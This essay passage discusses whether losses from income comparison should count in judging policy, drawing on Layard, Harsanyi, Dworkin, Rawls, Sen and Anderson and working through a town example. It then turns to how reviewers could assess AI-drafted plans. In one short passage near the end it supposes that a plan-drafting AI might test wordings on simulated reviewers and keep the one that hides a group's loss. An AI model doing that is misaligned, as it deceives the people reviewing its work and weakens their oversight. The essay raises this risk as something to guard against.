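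Different expectations about their own future gains could explain why Russians welcomed other people's gains while Kenyan lottery losers resented them. The losers had heard that they would get nothing later, while the Russians could still hope. However, the losers also lived next door to the winners and had been just as poor, so their trial cannot show which of these factors mattered most. A future trial could test the effect of expectations by paying villages in stages and telling a random half of those still waiting when their money would come. If the tunnel effect is real, the villages given a date should be more satisfied than the others while they wait, and much angrier if the payment is late.

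## Whether losses from comparison should count

The Kenyans who lost the first lottery became less satisfied because their neighbours had won, although nobody had taken anything from them. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether such a loss is a reason to act differently.

Suppose instead that the town's raise is unequal. Its 1,000 workers each earn 40,000, and a new industry raises the incomes of 50 of them to 400,000 and those of the other 950 to 42,000, while prices stay the same. Average income rises to about 60,000, as it would if everyone got the 50% raise, and every worker can buy more than before. But with k and s at 0.5, satisfaction rises by 1.05 points for each of the 50 and falls by 0.08 for each of the 950. The losses add up to about 73 points and the gains to about 53, so the town's total falls by 20.

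If nobody compared incomes, the total would rise by 81 points. The break-even value of s is about 0.40, and four of the six estimates collected earlier are above it. Whether the new industry is good for the town may therefore depend on whether these losses count. If the extra money could be shared equally without shrinking, sharing it would be better whether or not they count, so the disagreement matters most when sharing is impossible or expensive.

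### Distress as a cost like any other

The economist Richard Layard counts losses from comparison in *Happiness and Public Policy* (2006). He thinks governments should maximise the sum of people's happiness, with extra weight for those who have little of it. On this view, if one person's raise makes other people unhappy, their unhappiness counts against the raise.

Layard works out what this implies for taxes in a model where everyone is identical and chooses how many hours to work. Each person's happiness depends on leisure and on their own income minus a fraction, a, of the average income. Someone who earns an extra pound enjoys the pound but also raises the average slightly, and the small losses to everyone else add up to a times the earner's gain. If people could agree on how many hours to work, they would value an extra pound at 1 − a times what it is worth to the earner. An income tax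 at rate t lets the earner keep 1 − t of the pound, so setting t equal to a leads people to choose the hours they would have agreed on.

When everyone earns the same, a is the comparison share. The estimates of s from 0.22 to 0.82 would then justify corrective tax rates from 22% to 82%. Layard doesn't conclude that taxes should rise from their present level, only that they should be higher than would be right if people never compared. (Frank's tax has a similar purpose but falls on spending.)

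Real people don't all earn the same. In *Optimal Income Redistribution When Individual Welfare Depends Upon Relative Income*, a 1976 working paper published in a journal in 1978, Boskin and Sheshinski had already modelled workers who differ in ability and choose how much education to get. In their model, a flat tax pays for an equal grant to everyone. The table shows the best tax rate for each of two governments in one version of the model, with the paper's measure of concern for relative consumption converted into s.

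| s | Government that maximises total welfare | Government that cares only about the worst-off person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 44% |
| 0.50 | 46% | 47% |
| 0.83 | 64% | 49% |

In the last row, the government that cares about everyone taxes more heavily than the one that cares only about the worst off. Its high taxes discourage education so much that average consumption is about a quarter lower than under the other government. The poorest workers also consume less, but they are less far behind others, and in the model this more than makes up for their lower consumption. So a government that fully counts comparison may make the poorest people poorer. Boskin and Sheshinski warned that concern for relative consumption makes a large difference only when it is very strong, and in 1976 they thought there was almost no evidence of such strong concern.

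The result is even less attractive in the town. If the 50 burned their extra money and the 950 kept their 2,000 each, the total would be 12 points above its starting level instead of 20 below. At these incomes, an extra pound for one of the 50 lowers the others' combined satisfaction by more than three times as much as it raises the recipient's.

Some libertarians object that such reasoning panders to envy. Layard replies that they "do not apparently mind pandering to greed." He would like education to make people less envious and less greedy, but thinks taxes should suit people as they are now. He also doubts that the desire for status could ever disappear, since male monkeys' serotonin levels rise and fall with their rank.

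He is right that an envious person's unhappiness is as real as a greedy person's pleasure, but a greedy person can enjoy a new car without anyone else going without one. The formula also counts the displeasure of people who lose a lead. If the 950 later caught up with the 50, the 50 would become less satisfied, and this would count against letting the others catch up. Wirt (2026), in *Humanomics, Envy, and Social Behavior*, argues that envy requires people to see themselves as inferior to someone, so the displeasure of the 50 would not be envy. Their displeasure seems to deserve less weight than that of the people below them, but a simple sum of satisfaction counts both equally.

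### Leaving envy out

John Harsanyi, also a utilitarian economist, refused to count hostile feelings. Heath (1988) explains that he based judgements about social welfare on people's moral preferences, meaning those they would have with an equal chance of being anyone in society, and not on their personal ones. In a 1977 essay, Harsanyi argued that sadism, envy, resentment and malice should carry no weight when we add up what individuals want. He reasoned that we care about other people's wishes out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help that person hurt another.

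Heath objects that putting Harsanyi's theory into practice would probably violate one of its own basic principles. The theory at least has an obvious tension, because Harsanyi held that people's own wants determine what is good for them but here overrules some of those wants.

His argument also covers fewer of the 950 than it may seem to. It applies to a worker who wishes the 50 would lose their money, but not to one who wishes them well and still feels like a failure whenever he drives past their houses. The second worker isn't asking anyone to hurt the 50, so goodwill gives us as much reason to care about his unhappiness as about any other kind. Satisfaction surveys include both workers' feelings in s.

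In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave a different reason for excluding some preferences. He called a preference personal if it concerns what someone will have or do, and external if it concerns what other people will get. Suppose Anna and Ben both want the same scholarship, and Anna's friends want her to have it. If we count the friends' wishes, Anna's claim gets more weight than Ben's just because she is popular. Counting envy would instead give someone's gain less weight because others dislike it. Dworkin thought that counting external preferences denied people equal treatment.

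He recognised that the two kinds of preference are hard to separate in practice. For example, a worker who wants fewer rich people in town may simply want to afford a house with a view, which is a personal preference.

Dworkin later used "envy" in a technical sense, distinct from the feeling. He called a division of resources equal if nobody would prefer someone else's share. The 950 would presumably all prefer 400,000 to 42,000, so the new division fails this test even if they are delighted with their raise. It might pass if the 50 had earned their money by taking on work or risks that the others were free to take on but declined.

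John Rawls dealt with envy in two steps. In *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition, 1999), he imagines people choosing principles of justice without knowing what their place in society will be. He first assumes that they feel no envy, so they wouldn't accept less for themselves just to make sure that others had less. They would allow income inequalities only if these benefited the worst off. The new industry meets this standard if no other arrangement would give the 950 more than 42,000.

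Rawls then asks whether a society based on these principles would produce enough envy to undermine it. He excuses envy when people have so much less than others that it damages their self-respect and nobody could reasonably expect them to overcome it. Such envy is more likely if they already doubt their own worth, are constantly reminded of the difference and see nothing constructive they could do about it. Rawls considers the social conditions for self-respect among the most important things a just society provides, so excusable envy suggests that something may be wrong with the society. The 950 probably don't qualify, since nearly everyone they know is in the same position, but a few people left behind in a town where most others became rich might.

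Rawls also distinguishes envy from resentment, which is a complaint that others got ahead unjustly. Some of the low-paid Californian employees may have felt resentment in this sense. Whether such a complaint should count depends on whether it is correct, which we can't judge from the strength of the feeling.

### What a low rank stops people from doing

People who fall behind can also lose things that have nothing to do with how they feel about others. The economist Amartya Sen made this point in *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (1983), a lecture on whether poverty is absolute or relative. He thought poverty could not just be inequality. During the Dutch famine of 1944–45, hunger was so widespread that inequality may have changed little, but poverty plainly increased. And it would be absurd to call someone poor because they could buy only one Cadillac a day when others could buy two.

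But Sen also saw that having less than others can leave people unable to do something they could do before. His main example comes from Adam Smith, who observed that in eighteenth-century England even the poorest respectable person would be ashamed to appear in public without leather shoes. Such a person needs shoes to avoid shame altogether, not just to be less ashamed than the neighbours. Sen calls what people are able to do or be their capabilities. The capability to appear in public without shame is the same in every society, but it takes more goods in a richer one.

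Shame is only one of Sen's examples. Where most families own cars, public transport may be poor, so a family without a car has more trouble getting around than it would in a poorer country. Where most people have freezers, shops may change in ways that make it hard to manage without one. A child may need a television to keep up at school if teachers expect every pupil to have one.

Customs and services tend to follow the majority, so on Sen's account 50 rich neighbours pose little risk to the 950. The risk is greater when most people gain and a few don't. If 950 workers could afford cars and the other 50 could not, the bus company might cut its routes. The 50 might then have no way to get to work, even if their own incomes had risen by 2,000. This absolute loss would count even if they envied nobody.

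Sen's approach doesn't specify which community sets the standard for poverty. Peacock (2017), in *An Embarrassment of Riches and a Surplus of Shame*, shows that it allows for the "affluent poor", people who are well off by ordinary standards but count as poor in a richer community. For example, a family earning 200,000 might feel ashamed of its kitchen in a suburb of millionaires. The Cadillac example suggests that Sen would not want to call this family poor, but defining poverty by the capability to avoid shame doesn't by itself rule that out.

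The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift make a similar argument about education, which they consider a positional good. Brighouse (2004) notes in *More on Positional Goods* that having less of such a good than others can reduce its absolute value to its owner. Suppose 100 equally good pupils apply for 20 university places, so each has a 20% chance. If ten of them get private tutoring that guarantees them a place, the other 90 compete for the remaining ten places and their chance falls to 11%. These 90 have learned as much as before, but their education is now worth less to them in the competition. It would be worth less even if their own school had also improved a little.

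Brighouse and Swift (2006), in *Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods*, concluded that taking an educational advantage away from some pupils can make others better off in absolute terms. It may also make the competition fairer. They accept that education has other benefits, so unequal schooling can harm people in one way while helping them overall. In the example, the tutored pupils might become better doctors and treat the other 90. Kotzee (2013), in *Educational Justice, Epistemic Justice, and Leveling Down*, thinks their argument fails on its own terms and pays too little attention to what education is worth apart from competition.

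There may also be better remedies than banning tutors. The philosopher Devon Cass considers economic growth and removing the positional element as alternatives. With 40 places instead of 20, the untutored pupils' chance would be 33%, higher than before anyone hired a tutor. This works only if the number of places can grow and employers don't respond by demanding another degree, as Hirsch observed they do.

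### How people stand to one another

In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Elizabeth Anderson argues that equality is a relationship between people, not mainly a matter of who has how much. Its opposite is oppression, in which some people dominate, exploit or exclude others or treat them with contempt. In her view, citizens owe one another whatever each needs to avoid oppression and take part in society as an equal.

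Envy does not oblige anyone to give up what they have. Anderson sums up the envious person's thought as "I want what you have", and finds it hard to see why that want should create an obligation. She criticises Dworkin for making equality depend on an absence of envy, though this is a little unfair, because his test doesn't require anyone to feel envious.

Anderson would ask what the 50 can do to the 950 with their new wealth. If they own the industry, they may be able to dismiss anyone who votes against their candidate for mayor. The 950 would then live at the mercy of the 50, even with 2,000 more to spend. If the law prevents this, and the 950 can still take part in town life as equals, she finds the income gap much less troubling. The acceptable size of the gap depends partly on how easily the rich can turn money into status or political influence. She therefore thinks Rawls asks too much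 in forbidding every inequality that fails to benefit the worst off, since people in the lower middle might have to sacrifice a lot for trivial gains at the bottom.

Anderson's account explains why a change can wrong people who are content. A worker who never disagrees with his employer may not notice how much the employer could do to him. But the account is less useful for deciding how much inequality is too much, because wealthy people often find ways to influence politics despite rules against it. A gap that is harmless in one town could be dangerous in another with weaker laws.

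### Making the better off worse off

Anyone who objects to the new industry has to answer the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, burning the extra money of the 50 would make the town better in at least one way, even if it helped nobody. Derek Parfit, the philosopher who made the objection well known, argued that if it is bad in itself that some people can see while others are blind, it would be better in one way if everyone were blind.

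Parfit (1997) describes an alternative, the priority view, on which benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is in absolute terms. A benefit to someone badly off would matter just as much if nobody else were better off. Buchak (2022), in *Relative priority*, defends an intermediate view that gives more weight to people who are worse off than others but denies that being worse off than others is bad in itself. Leaving feelings aside, on both views it is better if everyone gains, and there is no reason to destroy anything.

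The philosopher Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that the objection can be resisted. The objection assumes that nothing can be worse in any way unless it is worse for somebody. Temkin doubts this, because many people think it would be bad if the wicked were happier than the good, even if that made nobody's life worse. Someone who shares that intuition can also consider inequality bad even if it harms nobody, although most such people would still not want to blind the sighted to make everyone equal.

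The objection doesn't straightforwardly apply to Layard, because if people do compare incomes, burning the money makes the 950 feel better. A critic has to argue instead that this is the wrong kind of benefit, as Harsanyi and Dworkin do. The objection applies even less to Harsanyi and Dworkin, because they don't count people's pleasure at others' losses.

The levelling-down objection also doesn't apply to the arguments about capabilities, education and power, because levelling down can help somebody in those cases. School uniforms stop rich pupils from wearing expensive clothes, which can spare poor pupils some shame. A limit on political donations takes an option away from the rich but gives everyone else more say. According to *Priority and Position*, even someone who cares only about people's absolute well-being has a reason to share positional goods equally. That reason can still be outweighed,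 because uniforms cost money and pupils would learn less without good tutors.

Rawls's view also allows some levelling down. If a large gap in income destroys the self-respect of the worst off, they may be better off overall with a smaller gap and slightly less money. But he gives no way of calculating how much income self-respect is worth.

### Four losses in one score

Each of the 950 would report about 0.08 points less satisfaction, but any of four different losses could produce that drop.

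| Loss | What may have happened to a worker | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Envy | He minds that the 50 have more. | A smaller gap, or fewer reminders of it |
| Shame | He can no longer afford what people in the town expect of a respectable family. | More money, or less expensive customs |
| Lost opportunity | The children of the 50 take the university places his daughter would have got. | More places, or a different way of choosing |
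| Lost power | The 50 can decide whether he keeps his job. | Employment law, or a choice of employers |

The case for counting envy is the weakest of the four. The worker's unhappiness is real, but he has lost only his contentment, and he could get it back without anyone giving him anything. In the other three cases, he can no longer do something, or someone can now do something to him. Those losses would remain even if he stopped comparing himself with the 50.

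Real cases often combine several of the four. When Norway's tax records went online, a child whose classmates learned that her parents were poor may have envied those classmates. If they bullied her for being poor, she also had to live with their contempt. In Frank's example of a family that spends less than others on housing, the parents may feel ashamed of the house, and the children lose the chance to attend a better school.

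How far satisfaction falls is also a poor guide to how serious the loss is. Envy should lower a person's satisfaction score almost by definition, because it is unpleasant. A lost opportunity may not affect the score for years, since parents of a five-year-old don't yet know whether universities will reject her. A worker whose employer has gained the power to dismiss him at will may report no change until he needs to complain.

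## Weighing relative and absolute gains in an AI-drafted plan

Once a reviewer has decided which losses from comparison count, they still have to work out where a plan would cause them. No published procedure for this seems to exist. The steps below are inferences from the research on comparison, and nobody has tested them together.

Suppose an AI system drafts a plan for a whole country and describes its effects on a typical resident. Her income rises by 50%, and a new treatment ends her chronic back pain. Her son gets an AI tutor, which raises his chance of getting into a good university from 20% to 30%.

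The reviewer can start by rewriting each benefit as one that everyone receives. The pain treatment is worth just as much to her, because her neighbour's relief does not reduce her own. The raise is worth somewhat less, and the tutor much less. If every child has a tutor and the number of places stays the same, the average chance of a place is still 20%, and the only benefit left is whatever the children learn.

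People who imagine a private raise may forget their neighbours, but rewriting the question to mention the neighbours may make them overestimate how much they would compare themselves with others. To guard against this, the organisers can show half of the reviewers the private version of each benefit and the other half the shared version. If the two groups rate the pain treatment alike but the raise differently, the ratings of the raise depend on imagined comparison, and the organisers can check them against the estimates of s.

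The raise needs more than one value of s, because the resident spends only some of it on positional goods. Suppose she spends half on heating and dental care, with an s of 0.1, and half on a bigger house and smarter clothes, with an s of 0.7. Her overall s is then 0.4, and the shared raise is worth 0.12 points to her if k is still 0.5. The values 0.1 and 0.7 are invented, because researchers have few reliable estimates of s for particular goods.

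The reviewer also has to identify who each group of residents will compare themselves with. Suppose a plan raises nurses' pay by 20% and doctors' pay by 60%. At s = 0.5, a nurse who compares herself with other nurses gains 0.05 points, but one who compares herself with the doctors on her ward loses 0.03 despite her raise.

Timing also affects satisfaction. If half the country gets the 50% raise a year before the other half, the people still waiting are 0.05 points less satisfied during that year than before the plan, and those who already have the raise are 0.15 points more satisfied. Once everyone has the raise, everyone is 0.10 points more satisfied than before the plan, so the early group's satisfaction falls when the others catch up. A firm date for the second raise might make the wait easier. Keeping the list of early recipients private might also help, though a public list makes cheating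 harder.

The reviewer can predict mood separately from life evaluation by estimating how much of an ordinary day under the plan people will spend in pain, at work or with friends. If comparison affects life evaluation more than mood, a plan could improve people's daily mood while lowering their ratings of their lives.

### Two plans for the same town

The last step is to check whether the conclusion changes when the calculation is repeated over a range of s. In this example, Plan A raises every income in a town by 50%, while Plan B doubles the incomes of the upper half and raises the rest by 20%. People compare themselves with the average of everyone's log income, which a few very high incomes raise less than they raise the ordinary average. Log income rises by 0.405 for everyone under Plan A. Under Plan B it rises by 0.693 for the upper half and 0.182 for the lower half, or 0.438 on average.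 The table shows the change in satisfaction, in points, with k at 0.5.

| s | Plan A, everyone | Plan B, average | Plan B, upper half | Plan B, lower half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.24 | −0.02 |
| 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.17 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | −0.13 |

Plan B has the slightly higher average at every s below 1, so a reviewer who considers only total satisfaction will choose it without needing to know s. A reviewer who cares only about the people who gain least will choose Plan A, also without needing to know s.

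The value of s matters to someone whose view lies between these. If a point of satisfaction counts 1.2 times as much when it goes to the lower half, Plan B is better when s is below about 0.28 and Plan A is better above that. The value also matters to a reviewer who rejects any plan that leaves people less satisfied, because the lower half becomes less satisfied when s exceeds about 0.42, as it does in four of the six estimates. But a reviewer who uses Davidad's minimum requirement, that everyone can still obtain their previous standard of living, could accept either plan at any s, since even the lower half can buy 20% more.

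A reviewer who gives no weight to envy can't set s to zero, because s may also include shame, lost opportunities and lost power. If s were 0.5 and envy made up a third of it, leaving out envy would turn the lower half's loss of 0.02 points into a gain of 0.02. No study has divided s in this way.

The verdict also depends on the average that people compare themselves with. Suppose everyone in the town starts with 40,000 and compares themselves with the ordinary average, which rises to 60,000 under Plan A and 64,000 under Plan B. The two plans then produce the same average satisfaction at s = 0.5. Plan B is better below that value and Plan A above it, so even the reviewer who only adds up satisfaction now needs to know s. If people compare themselves only with their own half of the town, nobody loses under Plan B when s is below 1.

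All these differences are small. At s = 0.5, Plan B's lead in the table is about 0.008 points before rounding. In Odermatt and Stutzer's data, losing a job in a plant closure lowered satisfaction by 1.08 points in the first year. If even one worker in a hundred lost their job under Plan B, its lead would disappear. A reviewer may therefore learn more by checking how a plan affects jobs and health than by refining the estimate of s.

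### Owners, foreigners and the past

The estimates of s come mostly from people comparing themselves with colleagues, neighbours or people of similar education. A plan built on advanced AI could make other comparisons important, and there is little evidence about those.

The owners of AI are an obvious example. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that income from AI will be even more concentrated than income from other capital. It cites an estimate that the Gini coefficient for public stock ownership in the United States exceeds 0.9, on a scale from 0, where everyone owns the same amount, to 1, where one person owns everything. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* describes the usual reasoning that if machines can do everything people can and outnumber them, the machines' owners will collect more income than workers do. The essay considers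 this reasoning too quick because it ignores the demand for human-made goods.

How much ordinary people would mind others becoming far richer is very uncertain. Suppose everyone starts with the same income, and 1% of people become a thousand times richer while nothing changes for the rest. With k and s at 0.5, the other 99% lose 0.02 points if they compare themselves with the average log income, 0.60 points if they compare themselves with the average income, and almost nothing if they care only about rank. These versions of the theory give similar answers in ordinary surveys, but here the predicted loss is about 35 times as large with average income as with average log income.

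People mostly compare themselves with those they know, which is a reason to expect the smaller loss. But owners could affect people who never think about them. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (artificial general intelligence) is often read as a warning about inequality between people, but its author says the main worry is that once AI replaces labour, societies have less reason to care about people, and those who already hold power can entrench it. People would lose just as much from this at s = 0, so a reviewer should assess it separately.

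Another gap in the evidence is how much comparisons with other countries matter. Suppose Plan A covers one country while incomes double in the country next door, and residents give both countries equal weight when they compare incomes. At s = 0.5 they gain 0.07 points instead of 0.10. The East German surveys don't settle the question, because factories were closing there at the same time.

Comparison with one's own past is hard to separate from ordinary adaptation, and it could make a plan's pace matter. A person who judges this year's income by last year's might enjoy five raises of 10% more than a single large one, even if the large one makes them richer sooner. The surveys come from economies that grew by a few per cent a year, so they can't show whether people would also get used to much faster growth.

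### Comparing oneself with AI

People can also compare themselves with AI systems, and everyone may fall behind these at once. *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?* (Reich and Teeny, 2025) reports eleven experiments with a total of 6,801 people. Participants saw a joke, a poem or another short piece of work and were told that either generative AI or another survey participant had made it. The work was the same in both cases.

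People who thought AI had written a short story were more confident that they could write a better one than people who thought a person had written it (5.0 versus 3.9 on a 7-point scale). More of them were also willing to try (23.5% versus 14.5%). Reich and Teeny attribute this to participants' low opinion of AI's creative ability, which made their own look better. When the text was a factual paragraph about rain, whether people thought AI or a person had written it made no difference. In an experiment with cartoon captions, people who thought they were following AI found their own captions funnier, but outside judges did not.

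Reich and Teeny collected these data between June 2024 and February 2025, when AI's jokes were easier to look down on. In two further experiments, participants became less confident when the researchers described the AI as emotionally deep or authentic. The same comparison could therefore start to hurt people as they come to respect what AI produces. But confidence about writing a story is very different from satisfaction with life, and each experiment took only a few minutes.

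Mathematicians have had a more serious version of this experience. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that human mathematicians are "forevermore dethroned as the main theorem-proving entities on planet earth." Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics, mentions a doctoral student who was stuck on a step in a proof. ChatGPT solved it at the first attempt, and the student began to wonder what the point was. The blogger, also a mathematician, wakes up every morning excited about the future of the field.

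AI's success hardly changes how mathematicians rank among themselves, so if they cared only about that ranking, the news should not have upset them much. Some were probably afraid for their careers, since a speaker at Berkeley told students two days later that their profession might not exist when they graduated. In *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*, Thompson (2026) interviews the mathematician Steven Strogatz and describes grief at the interruption of a conversation between people that goes back to Archimedes, as well as bruised egos and lost status. Mathematicians could feel that grief without comparing themselves with anyone. These are anecdotes, and the most upset people may be the most likely to speak to journalists.

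According to Xena, some mathematicians used to say the biggest prizes went to those who proved the hardest theorems, but now say the prizes reward deeper understanding. Critics call this moving the goalposts, but the blogger answers that specialists have valued understanding for decades. Either way, people may protect their self-respect by comparing themselves on something AI does less well, for as long as they can find it.

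In other occupations, working with AI may raise or lower a person's standing. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, interviewed 24 employees. Those in computing and healthcare expected their social image to suffer because others would wrongly assume that AI did most of their work, while service workers expected more respect for working with AI. Wang, Liu and Huang (2026), in *Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI*, surveyed 507 journalism and communication students in China. Those who compared their abilities with AI's more often were more motivated to learn about it, but also more anxious about losing future jobs to it, though the anxiety may have caused some of the comparing.

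Reviewers may also compare themselves with AI, which could distort their reviews. HIIG's *Emotionless competition at work*, an article from a German research institute, describes people who trusted an AI system much less after it outperformed them. Their trust fell even when they had lost to it at poker and the next task was unrelated. They also rated the system as less competent. A reviewer could similarly mark a plan down because a machine wrote it. Including some plans by human experts, and hiding who drafted which, would help to detect this.

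### Status in a world without material want

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, considers what people would live for if humanity developed superintelligence safely, governed it well and became so rich that nobody's work served a practical purpose. Absolute gains would then matter much less, since everyone would already have what money can buy, except things that depend on rank.

*If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, an Economist article on the book, points out that land would still be limited and that positional goods would probably survive. Daniel S. Smith's review notes that some people might keep working just to raise their status. In *A world without work?*, Alfano and Maffettone (2025) argue, much as Imas does, that this desire for status could sustain demand for human labour.

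Bostrom's scenario also includes the power to change human nature, so people could choose to care less about rank. This would lower s in the comparison formula. If s fell from 0.5 to 0.25, Plan A would add 0.15 points instead of 0.10, the same gain as increasing the raise from 50% to 84% with s unchanged. A reviewer who relied only on satisfaction scores would have to approve of a drug that had this effect, but many people would want to know its other effects and whether they could refuse it.

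### Simulating the public

Asking thousands of residents how they would react to a plan is slow, so the AI system that drafts it might simulate their answers instead. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, tested how well language models predict people's answers about life satisfaction. Six models received profiles of 93,901 real people from 66 countries and territories, with details such as age, work, hardship, trust and income, and predicted each person's answer on a scale from 1 to 10.

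The models predicted average satisfaction fairly well. Real satisfaction rose by 0.22 points for each step on a ten-step income scale, and the models predicted a rise of between 0.24 and 0.28. But among people at the same income step, the models' answers varied between 24% and 60% less than real answers did, so a reviewer who relied on them could misjudge how many people would be very dissatisfied. Still, the models correctly predicted that satisfaction varies most among the poor.

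This test provides little evidence about a shared raise, because people reported their income by placing their household within their own country's income distribution. Under Plan A nobody's place changes, so the income line in every profile would stay the same. In a follow-up, Powdthavee moved 2,000 of the profiles through all ten income steps, and Claude Sonnet 5 predicted an extra 0.15 points per step. But the follow-up changed only one person's position at a time, so it simulates the lone worker.

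A fairer test would be to have a model predict the results of trials in which whole communities gained at once. The test would need unpublished results, because the model's training data may include reports on the Kenyan trials. The training data may also include Easterlin's work, so the model could repeat his theory when the reviewer wants to know whether the theory is true.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a project in which training models on survey data reduced the gap between simulated and real opinions by 38% to 54% compared with prompting alone. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) states in its full title that these changes can worsen the fit of the overall distribution. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), which covered 64,000 people in 64 countries, found systematic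 errors for poorer countries with little presence online, where people may have the most to gain from a plan.

Simulations could also help someone manipulate reviewers. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) warns that people could use simulated publics to test manipulative messages at scale, and advises against replacing real surveys with simulations. An AI system that drafts plans could try thousands of descriptions of Plan B on simulated reviewers and keep the one that made the lower half's loss hardest to notice. Simulations seem safer for working out which groups and questions a survey of real people should cover, especially if someone other than the drafter runs the simulations.

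### What a pilot can measure

Introducing a plan in stages, as Drexler's open agency would, lets people judge each stage after living with it. The reviewer can ask about mood, life evaluation and reference groups before and after each stage, and stop the plan if the results are bad. East Germans' forecasts became much more accurate after a few years in their new society, so people's opinions of later stages should also be better informed.

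The difficulty is that a pilot gives the raise to only some people. Suppose half of a town's residents, chosen by lottery, get the 50% raise. With k and s at 0.5, the winners gain 0.15 points and the losers lose 0.05, a difference of 0.20. The difference would be 0.20 at any value of s, because winners and losers have the same reference income and its effect cancels out when researchers subtract one group's satisfaction from the other's. Researchers using a standard analysis would therefore predict a gain of 0.20 points from a raise for everyone, twice the true figure.

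Giving the raise to everyone in some towns and nobody in others avoids this problem, but only if people compare themselves with others in their own town. If half their reference group lives elsewhere, they gain 0.15 points in the pilot but 0.10 once the whole country has the raise.

A better design would vary the proportion of people who get the raise. If a quarter of residents get it in some towns and three-quarters in others, recipients should gain 0.18 points in the first group of towns and 0.13 in the second. Extending that linear trend to a town where everyone gets the raise gives a gain of 0.10. But answers in Powdthavee's survey data typically varied by about 2.2 points around the average for each income step, so researchers would need roughly 30,000 recipients in each group of towns to detect a difference of 0.05 points reliably. They would need fewer if they interviewed the same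 people before and after the raise.

The line may also bend as a plan nears full coverage. Some losses, such as the decline of public transport in Sen's example, may appear only once most people have gained. National prices, taxes and the political influence of AI's owners may hardly change until a plan covers most of the country. Participants who know that a pilot will end may save the money instead of changing how they live.

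A staged introduction could reduce some of these problems if the towns that go first were chosen at random, so that researchers could compare them with towns still waiting. But once every town has joined, researchers could only compare the country with its own past or with other countries, as they have had to do in fifty years of argument about economic growth.
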